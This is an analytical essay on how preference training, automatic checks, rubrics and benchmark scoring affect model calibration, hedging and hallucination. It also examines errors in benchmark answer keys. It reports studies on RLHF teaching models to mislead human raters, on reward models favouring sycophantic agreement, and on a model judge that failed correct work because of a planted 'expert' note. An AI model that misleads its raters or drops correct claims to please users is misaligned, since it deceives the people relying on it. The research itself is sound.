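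In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The reward model never received the stories. The model in training received only the beginning of each, which in roughly 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. When they provided the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. Still, the original experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading.

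A reward model that judges an argument about a story it can't see has no way to check the answer, so it can only reward the argument for sounding right. A rater who compares two answers about a drug she has never heard of is in much the same position, unless she has time to look the drug up.

Even a careful rater may not have a settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one in a survey or rating task. In their study, removing the most inconsistent raters from ratings of harmfulness changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. These were value judgements, so the figure may differ for factual questions. But a reward model cannot distinguish a considered preference from a guess unless the developer measures the raters' consistency.

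### Whether newer judges still penalize hedging

Developers increasingly use models instead of people to judge answers because models cost less. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether these judges react to hedging as people do. The researchers gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content. On one set of correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo became slightly more accurate.

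People who did the same task were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because here people were given the right answer. It suggests that people rely on tone mainly when they lack better evidence, while some model judges penalized hedging even when given the right answer.

The bias against hedged answers was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of cases. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, Llama chose them in only 22.8% of cases.

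Newer reward models also penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the reward model that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard ranking. All five preferred a wrong answer stated without hedging to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the correct answer made the reward models 22.6% less accurate on average at choosing it over a wrong one.

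Zhou, Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect in some of the same reward models in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and rewrote the better one to sound less certain and the worse one to sound more certain. They then counted how often a judge that had originally picked the better answer no longer did.

| Judge | Kind of judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
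|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | General model | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | Model trained to judge | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 6.3% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 28.1% |

Fein and colleagues also tested the Skywork model in the table. One explanation for the smaller effect is that Fein's answers were short and differed in little besides the fact and the hedge, while longer answers give a judge more content to compare. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also dropped rewritten pairs if a strong model no longer preferred the better answer. They did this to remove pairs whose content had changed in the rewriting, but it may also have removed the pairs most likely to fool a judge.

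Stronger judges seem less sensitive to tone but still affected by it. The general models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from them how the best judges of late 2026 behave.

Even a judge that can check an answer may grade it wrongly. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge inspected a database and confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows correctly. It still failed the program because a note, supposedly from an expert, said the work was faulty.

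Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple correction for the bias against hedging. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, *h*, before it calculates a score. To find a direction *p* that represents hedging, the team subtracted the average list for unhedged answers from the average for hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1. They then replaced *h* with *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p*, which removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*. After the correction, the models tended to prefer unhedged answers on questions where they could pick the right answer and hedged answers where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

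The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Reducing this tendency also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. A language model trained on such rewards could learn to drop a correct claim as soon as a user objects, whereas standing by the claim would be one sign that the model treats it as knowledge.

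Some developers deliberately penalize hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each word such as "possibly" or "seems" beyond a free allowance, which grows with the length of the description. Five hedges over the allowance cut the reward by almost 40%. This is meant to stop the model from avoiding errors by hedging everything, a reasonable concern because such descriptions would be of little use. But the penalty is the same whether or not the image is unclear.

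### What this does to calibration

Preference training can damage calibration even if judges never see a hedge. Suppose a model gives one diagnosis a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities roughly match how often each is correct. If the first diagnosis earns 0.2 more reward because judges find it better explained, and β is again 0.1, its probability rises to 92%. This increase reflects no new information about the patient, so the model now picks the first diagnosis far more often than the evidence justifies.

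Preference training also seems to change how models express confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after this training. The earlier versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and the later ones did the opposite. A version of GPT-3 that had learned only from sample answers still expressed uncertainty more often, which suggests that preference training caused the change. But OpenAI didn't build the GPT-3 versions for this comparison, so they may have differed in other ways too.

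In the same study, the nine models tested in 2023 were wrong, on average, in 47% of the answers in which they expressed certainty. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also found that the confidence models put into words didn't reliably match their accuracy, though it doesn't show that preference training was responsible.

Reward models may contribute to the problem. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on questions that it got right. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, ranged from about 0 to 0.35 across the five models. Correcting one model raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. They didn't test how much of this a language model picks up during training.

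Removing hedges matters because users treat a plain answer much like one that claims certainty. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions, the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain". When an answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. So if training removes "I think" from an uncertain answer, users lose the cue that would have made them check it.

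### Rewards from automatic checks

For some questions, a developer can replace the judge with a program. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, the program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the matching ones more likely. For programming tasks, the program usually checks whether the code passes a set of tests. Developers call rewards based on these checks verifiable rewards.

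Rewards can have a very large effect. If a matching answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0 and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a match by exp(10), or about 22,000. A correct answer that the model initially gave once in a thousand attempts would then appear in about 96% of them. Real training only approaches this figure, and it can't reward a correct answer that the model never writes.

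A program that checks only the final answer ignores how confident the rest of the response sounds, so it avoids the bias against hedging. But it also ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Unless the developer adds a penalty for errors, a wrong answer gets no reward, the same as "I don't know".

The check itself can be too weak. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. They chose this rule to imitate people, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little change in correctness. Chandna and colleagues point out that about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short in this experiment, which may explain some of the failures. But rewarding programs for passing two easy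 tests still favours any program that passes them, including programs that don't work.

Automatic checks suit arithmetic, programming, formal proofs and other fields where a short answer or a test can show whether a response is correct. Developers need thousands of questions, so they tend to choose ones with a single checkable answer. "What is 350°F in Celsius?" is easy to include. "Why did my cake sink?" is harder, because it has several possible answers and the right one may depend on what the cook says next. A developer could rewrite it as a multiple-choice question, but the model would then get no practice at asking follow-up questions, such as how long the cake was in the oven.

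Research on reward models has a similar gap. Fein and colleagues mostly tested questions with checkable answers, and they acknowledge that many important tasks don't have them.

### Rewards from expert rubrics

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each. HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics that doctors wrote for conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Rubrics like these can also supply rewards for training.

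A rubric can give credit for parts of an answer, and for asking a question or admitting uncertainty, which a check of the final answer can't do. Suppose a parent writes that her six-week-old baby has a fever. A rubric might give 5 points for telling her to get medical help urgently and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and take away 4 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that only tells her to get urgent help earns 5 of the 8 available points, or 0.625.

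The points make the panel's agreement the standard for a good answer. This is useful in medicine, law or teaching, where specialists agree on much of what a good answer should contain but no single wording is correct. It works less well when experts disagree, because the panel must then choose a side or leave the point out of the rubric. A panel also limits whose experience counts. The farmer who worked out how to prevent bloat in his cows would have no say in a rubric on cattle unless somebody invited him.

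A person or model must still judge whether each answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and tone may again affect the score if the judge is a model. GPT-4o marked down hedged answers even when given the reference answer, although a clear criterion ought to help. An average score can also hide rare but dangerous mistakes. The medical survey reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third, and that models still handle some situations, including emergencies, unreliably.

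### Three standards of justification

Each kind of reward implies a theory of what justifies an answer. Preference training treats an answer as justified if its audience approves of it. For many requests, the audience is the right authority. If someone asks for a wedding toast or a simpler explanation of inflation, whether it works is mostly for her to judge. Approval also draws on knowledge that people can't easily state as rules, since a reader can often tell that an explanation is confusing without being able to say why. For factual questions, approval is good evidence when it comes from people who have the time and the means to check, but developers go wrong when they treat the approval of people who can't check as evidence of truth.

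Automatic checks come closer to reliabilism, since they reward a model for how often it is right, however unconvincing it sounds. The best argument for them is that they can show everyone to be wrong, including the developer. A proof checker will reject a wrong proof even if every rater believes it, and other people can rerun the check. Passing such checks doesn't show that the model has good reasons for its answer, but a method that gives right answers to thousands of new problems is unlikely to be just lucky.

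The case for expert agreement rests on how people already depend on testimony. A parent can't run a clinical trial before deciding what to do about a fever, so she reasonably trusts doctors, who have evidence she doesn't. A published rubric also lets others see what the experts agreed on and argue with it, which is much harder with the preferences inside a reward model. But agreement is good evidence only if the experts formed their views somewhat independently and include people who know the relevant circumstances. A panel of hospital doctors may agree on advice that is useless to someone who lives a day's travel from a hospital.

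These standards overlap in practice because people write the reference answers. In the story experiment by Wen and colleagues, panels of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, while the people whose approval the team measured had three minutes each.

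## How scoring rules decide when a model should answer and when it should abstain

A developer can use a reference answer to check whether a model is right, but not to decide what the model should do when it isn't sure. That depends on how many points a wrong answer loses and how many "I don't know" earns. In *The Will To Believe* (1897), the philosopher William James distinguished two aims that people often treat as one, believing truths and avoiding errors. A person could avoid every error by believing nothing, while someone who cared only about truths would believe anything that might be true. James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who put avoiding errors first, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. Every scoring rule gives some weight to each aim, and evidence alone can't determine what those weights should be.

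### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

The expected score for answering is above 0 only if *p* is greater than the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The penalty that makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t* is therefore *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). With no penalty, *t* is 0, and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The table applies this rule to a model that is 60% sure.

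| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. A test can create the same incentives without deducting points by giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error.

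The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. A model that is 95% confident but right 60% of the time will answer even at the highest threshold in the table and lose 3 points per question on average.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces hallucinations and that benchmarks then discourage developers from removing them.

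Their argument about pretraining assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it isn't about models copying falsehoods. They compare writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. To use a language model as a judge, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They test this judge on an even mix of true statements from the text and random false ones, and prove that

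error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, the judge can only guess at random, so it is wrong half the time. The formula then implies that a model that writes a date will almost always be wrong, as one would expect when 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

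How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of those in fresh text of the same kind will concern people the model has never read about. A calibrated model gives dates about as often as the text does, so it will invent dates for roughly that share. The exact result subtracts small terms, which reduce 20% to about 19% with a billion training examples and perfect calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version that didn't allow for questions or for training text containing "I don't know".

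The argument is convincing for facts that follow no pattern, but it doesn't explain every hallucination. Publications are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often invented references. The team suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem also covers only models that have had no training beyond pretraining. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

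Benchmarks give developers little reason to encourage models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from popular leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help, so admitting ignorance may score lower than a hallucination.

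*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

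This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects models, because the team didn't measure how much developers adjust their training to suit leaderboards. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which could penalize errors in its own training whatever the leaderboards do, though its models would lose some places in the rankings. The automatic rewards described in the previous section may matter more than any leaderboard, because they usually score "I don't know" the same way leaderboards do and they change the model directly. Raters' dislike of hedging also discourages models from abstaining.

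### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalize errors and to state the penalty in each question, a format they call an open rubric. Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used stated penalties. Without a stated penalty, a model cannot adjust its caution to the scoring, so no single model will score best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, a single model could score best at every level by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high.

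They tried this on SimpleQA with four models. In one condition, each model simply answered. In the other, it answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores without and with this safeguard.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
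| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When only accuracy counted, the safeguard lowered every score, so a developer trying to rank higher on a leaderboard would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised every score whether or not the question stated the penalty, so penalizing errors was enough to reverse the result. Stating the penalty raised all four models' scores even without the safeguard. The team also reports that the safeguard helped when the question said there was no penalty, but in that case they had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that result isn't directly comparable with the others.

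When the question stated a higher penalty, of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored better. Stating the penalty didn't prevent this, because the models overestimated their chances of being right.

The team acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Sorting every response into correct, wrong or abstaining is also crude. If someone asks for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" may be true and useful, but a strict grader gives it no credit.

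### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, a developer can ask for an answer along with the probability that it is correct. The scoring rule must then make honest probabilities pay. Statisticians call a rule that does this a proper scoring rule, and a common one is the Brier score, (*q* − *a*)². Here *q* is the stated confidence, and *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true probability of being correct is *p*, the average score is

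*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the best choice is *q* = *p*. A model that is right 60% of the time averages a score of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the distance between *q* and *a*, the same model would do best by stating 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score in training. Their reward is

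*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding *a* prevents this. When confidence is honest, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Adding *a* doesn't prevent the problem with some other proper rules. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes confident errors without limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with an honest 50% confidence would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

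Training on Damani's reward is equivalent to testing the model under the threshold rule at every threshold from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Suppose the rule gives 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error, and the model answers whenever *q* is greater than *t*. Its average score over all thresholds is then *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2 if the answer is correct and (1 − *q*²)/2 if it is wrong. In both cases this equals half of 1 + *a* − (*q* − *a*)², which differs from Damani's reward only in the added 1 and the factor of one half.

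The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

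| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The ordinary reward made calibration worse on the other tests, and the stated confidence of the model trained with it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

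The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. With an error of 0.21, stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. This kind of reward also teaches a model to predict whether its answer will match the reference answer, which helps users only if the reference answer is right.

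### How rankings change when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual recall in fields such as law, health and software with *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026). The test's main measure, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies a threshold of 0.5. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes a sample prompt that says admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so it is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1.

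A different model leads on each of the test's three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, while Fable is third with 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

These figures are enough to estimate how Carbon and Fable would compare at other penalties. Fable must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, since 68 − 22 = 46. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% is the share of wrong answers among its responses that weren't correct. That rate and its net score imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

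| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable leads at thresholds below about 0.35, and Carbon leads above that. The estimates use rounded figures and assume that neither model would change its behaviour. A model told that it would lose 9 points for each error might abstain more often, so the last two rows may understate Fable's scores.

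The hallucination rate can mislead on its own, because a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%. Argon's net score isn't in the top three, so it can't have answered much more than half of the questions correctly. In a mid-2026 edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can't have memorized much, so it probably declined to answer most of the questions.

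Models have improved on this kind of test since the benchmark launched in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) described frontier models as scoring only slightly above 0. The current leader scores 54, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. General ability did not predict the early results well. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-Omniscience* that the older Llama 3.1 405B did better than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which were more capable overall.

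### Who should choose the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each outcome means for the person asking. Suppose a correct answer is worth *B* to her, a wrong one costs her *H* and no answer costs her *A*. Answering is the better choice when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than −*A*, which gives a threshold of

*t* = (*H* − *A*)/(*B* + *H*).

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0. Now suppose a nurse asks a model for a drug dose and has a reference book beside her. She loses almost nothing if the model abstains. If a wrong dose would do 19 times as much harm as a right answer would do good, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If she has no book and the patient will get worse without the drug, abstaining also does harm. If the benefit of a right answer (*B*) is 1, the harm of a wrong one (*H*) is 19 and the harm of abstaining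 (*A*) is 9, the threshold falls to (19 − 9)/20, or 0.5.

So even a fixed threshold for all medical questions would be too simple. The direction of an error also matters. Kalai and colleagues mention a sign that gives an elevator's capacity, where too high a figure is dangerous. Similarly, wrongly telling the parent of a feverish baby to wait is worse than sending them to hospital unnecessarily.

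A benchmark can't account for all this, but any single score it reports implies a threshold. Artificial Analysis uses a threshold of 0.5 for both health and humanities questions. This is more sensible than the 0 implied by plain accuracy, but it still reflects a judgement about how bad errors are, which readers who see only the ranking won't notice.

The user bears the consequences, so she has the strongest claim to set the threshold, for example by asking the model to answer only if it is 90% sure. But she may not know how harmful a wrong dose would be, and the SimpleQA results suggest that a model may overestimate how likely it is to be right and answer when it should abstain. Developers therefore have to choose defaults. For medicine, it would make sense to set these with clinicians, who know how different errors affect patients, and to let users ask for a best guess when they need one.

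Benchmark makers don't need to choose one threshold. If they publish the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses, a hospital and a quiz app developer can each apply their own penalty for wrong answers. Benchmark makers could also run the test at several stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues propose, to find out whether a model abstains more often when the penalty is higher.

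## How benchmarks decide which answer is correct

The scoring rules in the previous section can be applied only after someone has decided which answers are correct. Benchmark makers decide this in several ways, each relying on a different authority. Their choice also limits which questions a test can include, because nobody can score a question without a standard for correct answers.

### Five ways to set the standard

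MMLU, the exam-style benchmark that several earlier experiments used, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for American graduate-school and medical licensing exams. The correct answer is the one in the exam's answer key.

For GPQA, released in 2023, Rein and colleagues had people who held or were pursuing doctorates write 448 hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question. They chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognized. Skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, even with web access and plenty of time. Many developers report results on a subset of 198 questions, chosen mainly because the experts agreed with the writer and most outsiders were wrong.

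OpenAI required every question in SimpleQA to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. A second person answered each question without seeing the question writer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and 94.4% of those answers matched the agreed ones. After looking into the mismatches, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed. Two people can still agree on a wrong answer if both copied it from the same web page.

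FActScore, which Min and colleagues released in 2023, uses Wikipedia instead of an answer key. A model writes a biography, the researchers split it into short claims, and the score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention therefore lowers the score as much as a false one.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and an answer that warns of arthritis counts as false. TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system such as astrology counts as false. In practice, Lin, Hilton and Evans, who wrote the test, judged which answers were true themselves and supported each answer with a published source.

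| Test | Authority | Knowledge that cannot enter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The examiners who wrote the key | Anything no exam in its subjects asks about |
| GPQA | Scientists who agree with one another | Open disputes, and anything easy to look up |
| SimpleQA | Two people who find the same answer | Answers that vary with time, place or circumstances |
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Facts that no Wikipedia editor has added |
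| TruthfulQA | Its authors, citing published evidence | Claims with no published evidence, and truths that hold only within a tradition |

Other tests take their facts from a database. Fierro and colleagues point out that most research on what models know draws its true statements from knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked pairs such as Germany and Berlin. A program can then remove any question with more than one right answer. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) did this in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* when they built a benchmark of how models respond to users' false statements. They excluded facts like Benjamin Franklin's occupation, because he was a politician, a scientist and an author. This was reasonable, since telling a model that Franklin was a dentist doesn't contradict the fact that he was a politician. But the filtered database contains only facts that answer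 questions with one right answer.

### A question about cows

Suppose a neighbour asks the farmer from the section on filters when he can let his cows onto the clover in the morning. The farmer would tell him to feed them hay first and wait until the dew is off.

MMLU's 57 subjects do not include farming or veterinary medicine, so the benchmark does not include the question. The question would not qualify for GPQA because anyone can find advice about bloat on the web. If the writer made it harder by describing a particular pasture, experts who had never seen that pasture might disagree about the answer. The question would not qualify for SimpleQA, which requires a single answer, because the right time depends on the weather and the pasture.

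FActScore's method would accept "wet clover can cause bloat" if Wikipedia contains that fact. It would count "the low field is dry by ten" as unsupported, since no encyclopedia covers the low field. TruthfulQA is the least restrictive, because it can accept several true answers to a question. But most of its questions target misconceptions, and an answer would need published evidence, so the farmer's six years without losing a cow wouldn't be enough.

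All five tests exclude the question for reasons other than the farmer being wrong. Each rule makes sense for its own test, but a developer who sees high scores on all five could mistakenly conclude that the model knows most of what people know. Filters that favour school-like text leave similar gaps in the training data.

### Audits of the answer keys

Even within these limits, the answer keys contain many mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's subjects and published the results as MMLU-Redux. They looked for unclear questions or options, questions with no correct option or several, and wrong keys. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. The reviewers judged which answers were correct using what they knew and could look up.

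*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a newer and harder test, had a similar problem. Its makers intended its 2,500 expert-written questions to be the final academic benchmark of their kind. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that used only text. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse found the papers with its own agent and had outside experts help judge the answers, so it judged correctness by the published literature as interpreted by an AI system and those experts.

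The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The makers also let errors through by keeping questions that leading models had failed, since a model that answers correctly will "fail" any question for which the answer key is wrong.

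To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80% of the others. The makers discard the questions that models get right. They keep nearly all of the wrongly keyed questions, which are 5% of the total, and a fifth of the rest, which is 19%. The share of wrong keys among the questions they keep is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.21.

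If models could answer 90% of the correctly keyed questions, the share would be 34%. Selecting questions this way therefore concentrates mistakes more as models improve. The numbers are invented, but they show that the error rate can be high even when the experts are careful.

The exam's makers later had several experts review each of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement with the official answer on about 18%. They noted that the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against an answer. Much of the difference between their result and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how many experts must disagree before an official answer is rejected.

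The largest correction was to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. Its problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people review them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on June 12 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These make up 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar.

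The correct answers on this benchmark ultimately rest on mathematical argument, which anyone with the training can check. But Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, so outsiders have to trust it on the rest. Epoch has good reason to keep them secret, since a model could memorize published answers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Each audit replaced one authority with another that is probably better but still fallible. Peer-reviewed papers can be wrong, and an AI system that checks an answer key may share the mistakes of the systems being tested. An audit is most convincing when others can examine its reasons, such as a paper that contradicts the key or a flaw in a proof.

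Errors in an answer key also change what a score means. If 29% of the official answers on a test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 71%. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of the test's mistakes. The rankings can stay the same if the errors lower every model's score by about the same amount, as seems to have happened with FrontierMath, but a small lead of one model over another may mean nothing.

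### Whether models separate belief from fact

For some questions, the correct answer doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. If a student says she believes that people use only 10% of their brains, the correct answer to "Does she believe this?" is yes, even though the claim is false. A tutor has to distinguish what she believes from what is true to find out what she has misunderstood.

In 2025, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues published a study of whether models can do this. Their benchmark, KaBLE, starts with 1,000 sentences in ten subjects, such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true according to sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half are versions the team made false by changing details. The team turned these sentences into 13,000 questions of 13 kinds. Some ask whether a sentence is true, some ask whether the speaker believes it, and some involve chains of knowledge,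 such as James knowing that Mary knows something.

The 24 models did well on plain facts. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the study, models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, correctly judged an average of 91.1% of the true sentences and 91.5% of the false ones. Older models averaged 84.8% and 71.5%.

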